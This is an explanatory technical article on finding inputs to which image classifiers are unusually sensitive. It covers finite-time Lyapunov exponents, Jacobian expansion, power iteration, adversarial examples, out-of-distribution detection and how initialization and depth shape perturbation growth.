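# Detecting inputs to which a neural network is unusually sensitive: Lyapunov exponents, Jacobians and perturbation growth

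## Sensitive, adversarial and improbable inputs

The sensitivity of a neural network at a given input is how much the network's output, or the values in one of its internal layers, changes when that input changes slightly. Sensitivity varies between inputs. Researchers measure it with tools from dynamical systems theory, chiefly Lyapunov exponents, which describe how fast two nearby starting points drift apart. They have used these measurements to find where a network switches from one answer to another, and to look for inputs that somebody has tampered with or that resemble nothing in the training data. Most of this work concerns networks that classify images.

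### Classifiers and their boundaries

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Every layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a second list (the biases) and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A common choice, the ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the classifier's answers match the labels on a large set of examples. The lists passed between layers are the network's hidden states.

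The network outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives positive values that add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0.1 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the predicted class is the one with the largest value. Engineers usually treat these values as probabilities and the largest as the network's confidence, although *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) cites several published warnings against this.

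Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, define the decision boundary as the set of inputs that have differently classified inputs arbitrarily close to them. For a network that takes two numbers, the boundary is typically a curve in the plane. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so the boundary is a 3,071-dimensional surface, which nobody can draw. Researchers study sensitivity partly because they hope it shows where that surface lies.

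### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) illustrates this with a photograph of a panda that a network labels correctly. After faint noise is added, the network labels it "wombat", although a person could not see any difference between the two images.

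Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" for deep networks. They picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to the image that would produce it, keeping every pixel within its valid range. The search succeeded on every network and sample they studied. They also compared these changes with random noise on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, which suggests that the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

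The size of a perturbation is commonly measured in two ways. The L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. The max norm, or L∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. An attack with a max-norm budget of 8/255 can change each value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, which for an image of 3,072 numbers allows an L2 norm of up to 1.74.

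Such small changes suffice partly because their effects add up over many inputs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered a weighted sum of *n* input values with weights of average magnitude *m*. Moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε*mn*. With ε = 0.01, *m* = 0.1 and *n* = 3,072, the shift is about 3. If the sum is the gap between two logits, that multiplies the odds between the two classes by about twenty. Their fast gradient sign method does the same to a deep network, using the gradient of the training loss in place of the weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the method with ε = 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15%, and the network put an average probability of 96.6% on the wrong labels.

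### Improbable inputs

An improbable, or out-of-distribution, input is one that is unlikely under the training distribution. *COOkeD* (2025) distinguishes semantic shift, where inputs belong to classes absent from the training data, from covariate shift, where the classes are familiar but the lighting, style or image quality has changed. Detectors usually target only semantic shift, because a good classifier should still recognize a dog in a darker photograph. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the usual "near" test is CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other things, and the usual "far" test is SVHN, which has photographs of street numbers.

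Sensitive, adversarial and improbable inputs are defined differently, and the three categories do not coincide. Sensitivity is a property of a particular network at a particular input. Whether an input is adversarial depends on how it was produced and on the correct answer. Whether it is improbable does not depend on the network.

### Two classes in one picture

*Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) works out a case that can be checked by hand, with two equally common classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of points with standard deviation σ. The best possible classifier puts its boundary halfway between the two centres. If *r* is an input's distance from that boundary, positive on the second class's side, then the probability of the second class is *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−α*r*)), where α is the distance between the centres divided by σ². The network's expansion, meaning the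 largest possible ratio of the change in *p* to a tiny change in the input, equals α*p*(1 − *p*).

Put the centres four units apart and let σ be 1, so that α is 4. Four inputs then come out as follows.

| Input | Distance from boundary | Distance from nearest class centre | Probability of second class | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous image | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| First-class image that an attacker pushed across | 2 | 0 | 0.9997 | 0.0013 |
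| Noise, far out on the second class's side | 10 | 8 | 1.0000 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Noise, far out along the boundary | 0 | 10.2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The ambiguous image is highly sensitive even though nothing is wrong with it. In this model, about 2.8% of ordinary draws land within a quarter of a unit of the boundary. In real test sets, according to *ADS-C* (2026), most images have a very wide margin between the leading class and the runner-up, but between 2.4% and 13.4% of inputs, depending on the dataset, are close to changing class. A rule that flagged every sensitive input would flag these ordinary inputs too.

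The attacked image has the opposite profile. If the attacker stops as soon as the label flips, the image is still beside the boundary, where expansion is high, but further pushing makes it about 750 times less sensitive than an input on the boundary. The drawing is slightly misleading here, because in two dimensions such a long push would turn the point into a real member of the second class, and the network would be right. In an image with thousands of pixels, the push can be spread so thinly that a person still sees the first class.

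Experiments on real networks agree with the profile. *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (Storm, Linander and colleagues, 2023) followed an attack that turned a handwritten 9 into a 4. Sensitivity was small at first, rose as the input neared the boundary and then fell again. Burfitt and colleagues found that after long training, many points away from the boundary had loss gradients so small that the computer rounded them to zero. *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (Kent, 2022) objects on similar grounds to sorting inputs by their Lyapunov exponents, because an adversarial input is not necessarily a better starting point for further attack.

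These expansions, however, are measured from the input to the probabilities. If the same two-cloud classifier learns with cross-entropy, the usual training loss, its logit is α*r*. This is linear in *r*, so the expansion from input to logit is α everywhere, and none of the four inputs stands out.

The noise on the second class's side is improbable, confidently labelled and very steady. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise to an MNIST network. It assigned a digit to 98.35% of them with a probability above one half, and its average confidence on those was 92.8%. In the same year, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images resembling white-noise static that networks labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves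 that the confidence of nearly every network built from ReLU layers can grow arbitrarily high far from the data. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports that some CIFAR-10 networks with standard training still give highly confident labels to images of street numbers.

These results concern confidence, which is only indirect evidence of steadiness. In the two-class formula, steadiness increases with confidence because *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks as *p* approaches 1, but a network whose logits grew steeper far from the data could be confident and still sensitive there. Improbable inputs are also not always steady. The noise image in the table's last row is as far from the data as the other noise image, but it lies on the boundary and has the highest possible expansion.

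### A network as a dynamical system

A dynamical system consists of a set of possible states, a notion of time, and a rule that determines later states from the current one. A trajectory is a starting state and all the states that follow from it. In some systems nearby trajectories converge, as when a damped pendulum comes to rest at the same point wherever it starts. In others they separate, which is called sensitive dependence on initial conditions.

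Kent's example repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Starting from 0.37, the trajectory runs 0.74, 0.48, 0.96, 0.92, 0.84. Starting from 0.38, it runs 0.76, 0.52, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16. If 0 and 1 count as the same point, as on a circle, the gap between the trajectories doubles at every step, growing from 0.01 to 0.32 in five steps. It cannot keep doubling, because no two points on this circle are more than 0.5 apart. The Lyapunov exponent is the rate λ for which a gap grows by a factor of approximately *e*^(λ*t*) over *t* steps. Here it is ln 2, or about 0.693. A negative exponent would mean that trajectories converge.

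In a neural network, the layer number corresponds to time and the hidden state to position. An input starts a trajectory that ends at the output. Two nearly identical images start close together, and the Lyapunov exponent measures whether the layers move them farther apart. The analogy is closest for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the state it receives. This update is the same as one step of Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (Kuehn and Wöhrer, 2026) builds on this equivalence.

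Storm and colleagues list several limits to the analogy. Each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step, whereas the doubling example repeats the same rule forever. Layers can differ in width, so the number of dimensions may also change. Training also shapes the weights, and a classifier only has to turn the typical gap between neighbouring examples of different classes into a clear difference at the output. Once it does that, the total stretching levels off, however many layers the network has.

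Extrapolating the growth rate per layer from one network to a deeper one can greatly overestimate the growth, as Kent's measurements show. In ResNet18, a residual network with 18 layers, small adversarial changes grew about 747-fold by the output, an exponential rate of 0.37 per layer. At that rate, they would grow by a factor of about 10²⁴ over the 152 layers of ResNet152. The measured growth factor, averaged over many inputs and attack sizes, was 847 for ResNet152 and 781 for ResNet18.

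Networks also have finite depth, whereas the classical theory concerns the limit of infinite time. Its central theorem guarantees that the exponent converges to a value that does not depend on the starting point. The appropriate measure for a network is therefore a finite-time Lyapunov exponent (FTLE), which averages growth over the layers a signal crosses. The FTLE varies from input to input, which makes it useful for finding unusual ones.

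### Detectors

A detector scores each input and flags those whose scores pass a threshold. The inputs it should flag depend on its purpose. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) distinguish ordinary images that the network misclassifies, out-of-distribution images and adversarial attacks. They observe that methods for catching ordinary mistakes often fail on the other two kinds of input.

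The true positive rate is the share of target inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. A looser threshold raises both. When target inputs are rare, even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than detections. If 10 images in 10,000 are adversarial, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% catches 9 of them and raises about 500 false alarms.

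To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the probability that a random target input scores higher than a random harmless one. Suppose two attacked images score 0.9 and 0.6, and two clean images score 0.7 and 0.2. The attacked image scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gives 1. An AUC near 0 means that the score separates the two groups well but ranks them in reverse.

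Attacked images can be less sensitive to noise than clean ones. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, added mild Gaussian noise to images and treated those whose label or confidence changed most as suspect. On CIFAR-10 networks, the AUC for detecting attacked images was 0.58 at a max-norm budget of 2/255, 0.22 at 4/255 and 0.06 at 8/255. At the largest budget, the attacked image was therefore steadier than the clean one in about 94% of pairs. Reversing the rule would catch the strong attacks but do worse than chance on the weak ones. It would also miss most images of street numbers, which the original rule separated from CIFAR-10 images with an AUC of 0.91.

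The result reversed when Kalita and Singh combined noise with rotation, blur, JPEG compression and changes of brightness and contrast. Attacked images were then less steady than clean ones, with AUCs from 0.73 to 0.83. In *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) likewise found that sliding a mask across an image changes the network's confidence more for adversarial images than for the originals. This is probably because blurring or covering part of an image removes some of the attacker's pattern, while a little noise leaves it in place. An attacked image can therefore be steady under tiny changes and fragile under larger ones. This may not hold for adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade the detector as well as fool the network.

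## Measuring how a small change grows through the layers

The FTLE at an input comes from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For a classifier that takes a 784-pixel image and produces ten logits, the Jacobian has ten rows and 784 columns. Multiplying it by a tiny change to the image gives the resulting change in the logits.

### The Jacobian as a product of layers

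In symbols, a layer computes *z* = *Wx* + *b* from its input *x* and then applies its nonlinear function, called the activation function, to every number in *z*. If *x* changes by a small amount *δ*, then *z* changes by *Wδ*. The bias *b* drops out because it is the same before and after. The activation function multiplies the change in each number of *z* by its slope at that number. Put these slopes on the diagonal of a matrix *D*, with zeros elsewhere, and the change that leaves the layer is *DWδ*. The same thing happens at the next layer, so after three layers the original change has become

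*D*₃*W*₃*D*₂*W*₂*D*₁*W*₁*δ*.

Everything in front of *δ* is the Jacobian, *J*. Storm and colleagues write it in this form for any number of layers. If the endpoint is the output probabilities, softmax adds one more matrix on the left, whose entries depend on the probabilities.

The weight matrices are the same for every input, so a hidden layer or the logits can be more sensitive at one input than at another only because the slopes depend on *z*. The slope of tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, is 1 at zero and almost 0 where the curve is flat. The slope of ReLU is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, so *D* switches neurons on or off. Johansson, Engsner and colleagues (2022) explain in *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* that a ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. The Jacobian therefore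 predicts the effect of a change exactly, as long as the change stays within one region.

In a residual network, a layer's factor in the product is the identity matrix plus the derivative of its correction *f*(*x*), as Kuehn and Wöhrer set out. Suppose that derivative multiplies the length of any change by at most 0.05. Each layer then alters the length of a change by at most 5%, and 50 layers multiply it by a factor between about 0.08 and 11.5. Without the identity matrix, the same 50 layers would shrink every change by a factor of at least 10⁶⁵.

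### Expansion and the exponent

The Jacobian *J* stretches input changes in some directions and shrinks them in others. All input changes of length 1 form a sphere, which *J* turns into an ellipsoid. The expansion is the length of the ellipsoid's longest half-axis, which equals the largest singular value of *J*. This singular value is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of *J*ᵀ*J*, and the matching eigenvector is the input direction that grows most.

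The FTLE is (1/*L*) ln(expansion), where *L* is the number of layers crossed. A positive value means at least one tiny change grows, and a negative value means all tiny changes shrink. *L* depends on the endpoint. Panahi and colleagues count *K* steps to the last hidden state, *K* + 1 to the logits and *K* + 2 to the probabilities. Dividing by *L* doesn't change the ranking of inputs within one network and endpoint, so it matters only when comparing different depths or endpoints.

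A network with two inputs, two tanh layers and no biases is small enough to work through by hand. Let both weight matrices be diagonal, with entries 2 and 0.5 in *W*₁ and 1.5 and 1 in *W*₂, so each output depends on only one input.

| | Input (0, 0) | Input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, values before tanh | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Layer 1, slopes | 1, 1 | 0.071, 1 |
| Layer 2, values before tanh | 0, 0 | 1.45, 0 |
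| Layer 2, slopes | 1, 1 | 0.20, 1 |
| Diagonal of the Jacobian | 3, 0.5 | 0.042, 0.5 |
| Expansion | 3 | 0.5 |
| FTLE | 0.55 | −0.35 |

At the origin, the slope of tanh is 1 in both layers, so a small change to the first coordinate grows by a factor of 2 × 1.5 = 3, and the FTLE is (ln 3)/2. At (1, 0), the first coordinate has reached the flat part of tanh in both layers, so a small change to it almost disappears. The second coordinate is more sensitive there, although the network still halves any small change to it.

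These figures apply only to tiny changes. Moving the input from (1, 0) to the origin, a distance of 1, changes the output by 0.89. The Jacobian at (1, 0) predicts a change of 0.042, about a twentieth of that. An input on the flat part of an activation function can therefore have a very low FTLE and still be sensitive to larger changes.

### Finding the expansion without building the matrix

Deep-learning software can multiply a vector by the Jacobian without storing the Jacobian. A forward derivative product takes an input change *v* and returns *Jv*. A backward derivative product takes a vector *u* at the output and returns *J*ᵀ*u*, using the procedure that computes gradients in training. According to the documentation for JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, each product requires about three times as much arithmetic as running the network once. Only the backward product needs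 memory that grows with the network's depth.

One forward product can reveal one column of the Jacobian, and one backward product one row. For a classifier with ten logits, ten backward products give the whole matrix, whatever the size of the image, and its singular values are then easy to compute. This becomes expensive for a classifier with 1,000 classes or a hidden layer with many thousands of numbers. Power iteration is cheaper in those cases:

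1. Choose a random direction *v* of length 1.
2. Compute *u* = *Jv*. The length of *u* is the current estimate of the expansion.
3. Compute *J*ᵀ*u*, rescale it to length 1 and use it as the new *v*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Each round multiplies *v*'s component along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the most-stretched direction soon dominates. In the two-layer example at the origin, starting from *v* = (0.6, 0.8) gives a first estimate of 1.84. After one round, *v* is (0.999, 0.037) and the estimate is 2.998, while the true value is 3. The estimate can never exceed the true expansion, so stopping early gives an underestimate.

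*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) proposed applying this method to the Jacobian of a whole network. For ReLU networks, Johansson and colleagues first run the image through the network and record which neurons are on. Then they send *v* forward and *u* backward with that pattern frozen and all biases set to zero. One round was accurate enough for their purpose, which was to penalize large expansions during training, but a detector that has to rank inputs with similar expansions may need more rounds.

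Power iteration converges slowly when the two largest singular values are nearly equal. In *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2022) recommend the Lanczos algorithm, which uses the same products but generally converges much faster. The products account for most of the running time in both methods, so a step takes about as long in either. Ten rounds of power iteration require about as much arithmetic as 60 ordinary runs of the network, while computing the full Jacobian of a 1,000-class network requires about as much as 3,000 runs.

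A simpler method follows one small random change through the network. Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, compare the change's length before and after each layer, record the logarithm of the ratio, and shrink the change back to its starting size before the next layer. They average these logarithms after discarding the first five layers. In a very deep network the change gradually turns towards a fast-growing direction, but a shallow network may end before that happens. In the two-layer example, a change along (0.6, 0.8) grows by a factor of 1.84, which gives an exponent of 0.31 rather than 0.55.

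### Random and worst-case directions

In images, the difference between a random direction and the worst one is much larger. Suppose an image has 784 pixels and the network's Jacobian there has rank one, so the output responds to changes along only one input direction. Suppose also that the network expands changes along that direction tenfold. A random change of length 1 spreads over 784 perpendicular directions. Its typical component along the sensitive one is 1/√784, or 1/28, so the output changes by about 10/28, or 0.36. In random tests, the network would appear to dampen changes to this image, although a change along the sensitive direction grows tenfold. Only about one random change in 200 would not shrink, and fewer than one in 10¹⁶ would grow threefold.

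The typical (root-mean-square) growth of a random change is the Frobenius norm of *J*, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, divided by √*n*, where *n* is the number of input values. Cui and colleagues cite the standard inequality that the Frobenius norm of a matrix of rank *r* is at most √*r* times its largest singular value. The Jacobian of a network with ten logits has rank at most ten, so typical random growth is at most √(10/784), or 11%, of the largest singular value for a 784-pixel image, and at most 6% for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values.

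Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, tested how well random noise reveals adversarial weakness. They split three datasets into two-class problems, such as aeroplanes against cats, and trained a separate network on each. They used a gradient-based attack to search for a small adversarial change to each image. For each image where the attack succeeded, they then tried 2,000 random changes, with lengths up to 2, 5 or 10 times that of the smallest successful attack. They also tested two pretrained ImageNet classifiers with the largest noise. The noise columns below give the share of attackable images that the network misclassified after at least one of the 2,000 random changes.

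| Test images | Open to attack | Noise up to 2× | Noise up to 5× | Noise up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

Two thousand attempts with noise up to twice the length of the attack almost never succeeded. Even at ten times the length, noise failed on more than 97% of the vulnerable ImageNet images, which have the most pixels.

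Sutton and colleagues also prove a bound for a flat decision boundary. If the boundary lies at distance *ε* and the noise comes from a ball of radius *δ*, the chance that one random change crosses it is at most ½(1 − *ε*²/*δ*²)^(*n*/2), which falls exponentially with the number of input values, *n*. For a CIFAR-10 image and noise ten times the distance, this is about one in ten million. Two thousand random changes per image should therefore produce a crossing for no more than one image in 5,000, but in the experiment they did so for 40.6% of images. The theorem thus explains why noise is a poor test of sensitivity but does not predict how often it succeeds. The boundaries of real networks may be far from flat at that range. The attack used to measure the distance may also have missed closer points on the boundary, and a true distance half the measured one would be enough to explain the 40.6%.

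The effect depends on images keeping some distance from the boundary. Sutton and colleagues construct a case in which the typical distance shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, but the success rate of random changes does not drop off. In their experiments, adding even large amounts of noise during training barely reduced vulnerability to attack and greatly reduced accuracy.

A sensitivity score based on random noise estimates the average stretching over all directions, while the FTLE measures stretching in the direction where it is greatest. Two images can have the same average but very different maximums, depending on whether the stretching is concentrated in one direction or spread over several.

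### How the starting weights set the average exponent

Before training, the weights are random, and their variance determines whether a typical change grows or shrinks. If a layer has *N* inputs and *N* neurons, and its weights have mean 0 and variance *σ*²/*N*, an input change of length *d* alters each neuron's sum by a random amount with variance *σ*²*d*²/*N*. Summing these variances over all *N* neurons gives an expected squared length of *σ*²*d*². The activation function then multiplies this by its average squared slope, *s*. One layer therefore multiplies the squared length by *χ* = *σ*²*s* on average, and the exponent is ½ ln *χ*, where the ½ converts squared length to length.

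The exponent is zero when *χ* = 1, which physicists call the edge of chaos. ReLU has slope 0 for about half the neurons and 1 for the rest, so *s* is ½ and *χ* = 1 requires a weight variance of 2/*N*. This is He initialization, a standard choice for ReLU networks. A 10% error in the variance has little effect over one layer, but over 100 layers a typical change grows 117-fold if the variance is too high or shrinks 194-fold if it is too low. Gradients pass backward through the same matrices, so they also explode or vanish, and training becomes unstable or very slow.

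The choice of activation function also affects whether a small change grows or shrinks. Lesser and Chowdhury randomly assigned each neuron either tanh or Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, in networks 20 layers deep and 500 neurons wide. The Lyapunov exponent was negative when tanh dominated, positive when Swish dominated, and zero with about 83% Swish.

In narrow networks, the average over many random networks can differ from what happens in a typical one. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) gives the example of a quantity that each layer multiplies by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. In most networks the quantity slowly shrinks, because one increase and one decrease together multiply it by 0.99. Its mean stays constant because it grows large in a few networks.

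*Optimal Initialization in Depth* (Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle, 2026) derives an exact exponent for networks without biases that use Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. With a slope of 0.1 and two neurons per layer, He initialization gives an exponent of about −0.82. Each layer then shrinks the signal to about 44% of its length, even though the mean squared length over all networks stays constant. The exponent approaches zero as the layers widen, and Kogler and colleagues propose scaling the weights so that it is exactly zero at any width. Their exponent describes the length of the signal, but it also describes a small change along the input's own direction, because doubling the input of such a network doubles its output.

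Caesar finds the same effect for small changes in tanh networks. At a width of 64 and a bias variance of 0.05, under the infinite-width formula, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output is 8% of its value at the output. Raising *σ*² by roughly 8/*N* keeps it at 83%.

These calculations all describe typical directions. A random square matrix whose entries have variance 1/*N* preserves the expected squared length of a change, but its largest singular value is about 2 for large *N*. A shallow network can therefore start at the edge of chaos and still have a positive FTLE.

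Training may erase much of the effect of the initial weight variance. Storm and colleagues trained networks of eight layers with 50 neurons each, starting with weight variances below, at and above the critical value. In all three cases, training shifted the distribution of FTLEs until it was centred near zero. They note that in an infinitely wide random network the exponent is the same for every input. Differences between inputs, including the ridges of high FTLE near decision boundaries, come from finite width and what the network has learned.

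### Larger changes and Kent's susceptibility ratio

The Jacobian may be a poor guide to the effect of an attacker's change, which has a finite size, so Kent measures growth directly. The susceptibility ratio of an input is the size of the change in the output divided by the size of the adversarial change that caused it. To find that adversarial change, Kent takes five gradient steps that push the output as far as possible from its original value, rescaling the change to a fixed size after each step. The attack does not need to change the predicted class, so the method also works for networks that are not classifiers.

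The 747-fold growth in ResNet18, an exponent of 0.368 per layer, was measured on 32 photographs of food with changes of size 0.0001. The ratio stayed fairly stable when the size of the attack varied by a factor of 1,000, which suggests that the network responds almost linearly over that range.

These figures are not directly comparable with an FTLE because Kent divides every length by the square root of the number of values, to put images and short lists of class scores on the same scale. This inflates the growth from a large image to 101 class scores, by a factor of about 39 if the images measured 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for a ResNet. In ordinary Euclidean length, the growth would then be about 19-fold and the exponent about 0.16 per layer. Comparisons between Kent's networks are unaffected as long as their inputs and outputs have the same sizes.

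To rate a whole network, Kent takes the geometric mean of the ratio over many images and attack sizes. This average is 781 for ResNet18, 791 for ResNet34, 854 for ResNet50, 893 for ResNet101 and 847 for ResNet152. Kent also built simpler convolutional networks with 2 to 64 layers and 32 to 256 channels (parallel feature maps) per layer. The table shows the range over the channel counts.

| Layers | Ratio before training | Ratio after training |
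|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5–0.7 | 577–610 |
| 4 | 0.6–1.0 | 1,470–1,696 |
| 8 | 1.3–2.8 | 2,144–2,537 |
| 16 | 7–15 | 2,361–2,846 |
| 32 | 92–135 | 2,988–3,257 |
| 64 | 49–96 | 2,046–3,103 |

Before training, growth is roughly exponential between 4 and 32 layers, at 0.17 to 0.19 per layer. Kent does not explain the drop at 64 layers. After training, most of the increase happens within the first eight layers and the ratio then levels off, as Storm and colleagues' account of training would suggest.

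Between the untrained and trained networks, the ratio rises about a thousandfold for the shallow models but only 22-fold to 35-fold for those with 32 layers. Kent describes the increase as several orders of magnitude for every model, which overstates it at 32 layers. Part of the increase may also come from the inputs, because Kent tested the untrained networks on random noise and the trained ones on photographs.

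Theory gives some support for both patterns of growth with depth. *Robustness in deep learning* (2022) derives upper limits on the effect of small changes in fully connected networks whose weights move little during training. The limit grows as a power of the depth with He initialization and can grow exponentially with other initializations. Real networks may stay well below these limits, and Kent's networks are convolutional rather than fully connected.

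Across models, the ratio had a correlation of −0.911 with accuracy after an attack of size 0.01. A strong correlation is unsurprising, since both figures measure what an attack does to the output. Networks of the same depth also have similar ratios, so the simpler networks provide fewer independent comparisons than there are networks.

Kent aimed to understand networks rather than particular inputs, and the geometric mean hides the differences between inputs. In the two-layer tanh example, the expansions at (0, 0) and (1, 0) are 3 and 0.5, but their geometric mean is 1.22. Finding unusually sensitive inputs would require keeping the ratio for each input.

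### Lipschitz constants and safe distances

The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. For a smooth network, it equals the highest expansion anywhere in the input space. The expansion at one input can be far lower, and so can Kent's average. Kent points out that no formula gives the exact constant for a deep network.

An upper limit on the Lipschitz constant is easy to compute, however. If no activation slope exceeds 1, the constant is at most the product of the largest singular values of the weight matrices. In the two-layer example this product is 2 × 1.5 = 3, which matches the growth at the origin but is six times too high at (1, 0). If the two entries of *W*₂ are swapped, the product is still 3, but the first coordinate grows by a factor of 2 × 1 and the second by 0.5 × 1.5, so the true constant is 2. The limit assumes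 that every layer stretches the same direction, and the resulting errors can build up over many layers. Johansson and colleagues compute the expansion of the whole Jacobian for this reason.

A certified robustness radius is a distance within which no change to the input can alter the predicted class. Kent estimates it by dividing the distance from the output to the nearest decision boundary by the susceptibility ratio. In Kent's example, a network gives five classes the scores 2.1, 0.6, 0.1, −0.5 and −1.1. The nearest boundary is where the top two scores meet at 1.35, so each must move by 0.75. On Kent's scale, this distance is √((0.75² + 0.75²)/5) = 0.4743. The paper prints 0.4703, evidently by mistake, because its final answer follows from the correct figure. With a susceptibility ratio of 25, the estimated radius is 0.4743/25 ≈ 0.019.

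This estimate is not a guarantee, and Kent says it substantially exceeds the certified radius. The ratio of 25 is an average over inputs, while a certificate has to cover the worst change to this particular input. If some change to this image grows 100-fold in the direction of the boundary, the label can flip at a distance of 0.0047, a quarter of the estimate. A five-step attack may also miss the worst change, which would make the measured ratio too low and the radius too large. Dividing by the Lipschitz constant, or by any upper limit on it, would give a valid certificate. The product of layer norms is one such limit, but the radius it gives may be too small to be useful. Kent defends the larger estimate as a distance within which a model is very probably safe.

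Kent also doubts that a certified radius is an adequate measure of sensitivity. Suppose attacks of the same size move one model's probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, and another's from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.45 and 0.55. Only the second model changes its answer, although the first model's probabilities moved three times as far. The distance to a new label depends on how far the top class leads as well as on how fast changes grow, so a sensitive input with a large lead can be harder to flip than a less sensitive one with a small lead.

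## Experiments on where sensitivity is high

In trained classifiers, small changes to an input usually grow most near a decision boundary. Kondo, Sunada and Niiyama (2021) found in *Lyapunov exponent analysis for multilayer neural networks* that finite-time Lyapunov exponents were higher near the boundary than far from it, and suggested that the exponent might help estimate how uncertain a classification is. Storm and colleagues examined how this pattern depends on a network's depth and width, and whether it also holds for images.

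### A circular boundary in the plane

In Storm and colleagues' simplest task, each input is a pair of numbers and a circle separates the two classes. They trained fully connected tanh networks of many shapes on 90% of 40,000 points, until each network classified at least 98% of points correctly. They then mapped the FTLE from the input to the last hidden layer across the input plane.

A ridge of high FTLE runs along the circle. The layers draw points of the same class together on either side of the ridge and move neighbours on opposite sides apart. In deep networks, the direction of greatest stretching crosses the ridge at a right angle, so moving a point along the boundary has little effect and moving it across has a large one. Researchers in fluid mechanics look for the same pattern, called a Lagrangian coherent structure, to find lines that divide a moving fluid into separate regions.

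These networks have no softmax, so their ridges have a different origin from the peak in the two-cloud example, where sensitivity was highest at the boundary only because of the conversion from logit to probability. The training loss may also matter. Storm and colleagues used squared error, and Panahi and colleagues prove that the choice of loss can determine whether a ridge appears at the logits.

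### Depth sharpens the ridges and width blurs them

To measure the contrast between ridge and background, Storm and colleagues compared the total stretching, which is the FTLE times the number of layers *L*, on the boundary and in the centre of the plane, far from the boundary. On the boundary, the total levels off at a constant, *C*₁, as *L* grows. Packing the training points more densely narrows the gap that the network has to stretch and makes *C*₁ larger. In the centre, the total falls with every added layer and is approximately ln *N* − *C*₂*L*, where *N* is the number of neurons per layer and *C*₂ is a second constant.

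These totals are logarithms. Converting them back into growth factors and dividing one by the other gives the ratio of stretching on the boundary to stretching in the centre:

*e*^(*C*₁ + *C*₂*L*) / *N*.

Each added layer multiplies this contrast by the same factor, and doubling the width halves it. The ridge disappears when the contrast reaches 1, and the width at which this happens grows exponentially with depth. Storm and colleagues fitted the formula to networks trained for 200 passes through the data and caution that its exact form may depend on the details of training.

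The ridge fades as a network widens because its largest singular value approaches the same limit for every input. A very wide network must then separate the classes in some other way, and Storm and colleagues suggest that it uses a random embedding. No straight line can separate the inside of a circle from the outside, but a plane can if each point is given a third coordinate equal to its squared distance from the centre, because the outer points then lie above the inner ones. A wide layer with random weights computes so many nonlinear functions of the input that some weighted sum of them comes close to this coordinate. The network can then learn to separate the classes by training only its output weights.

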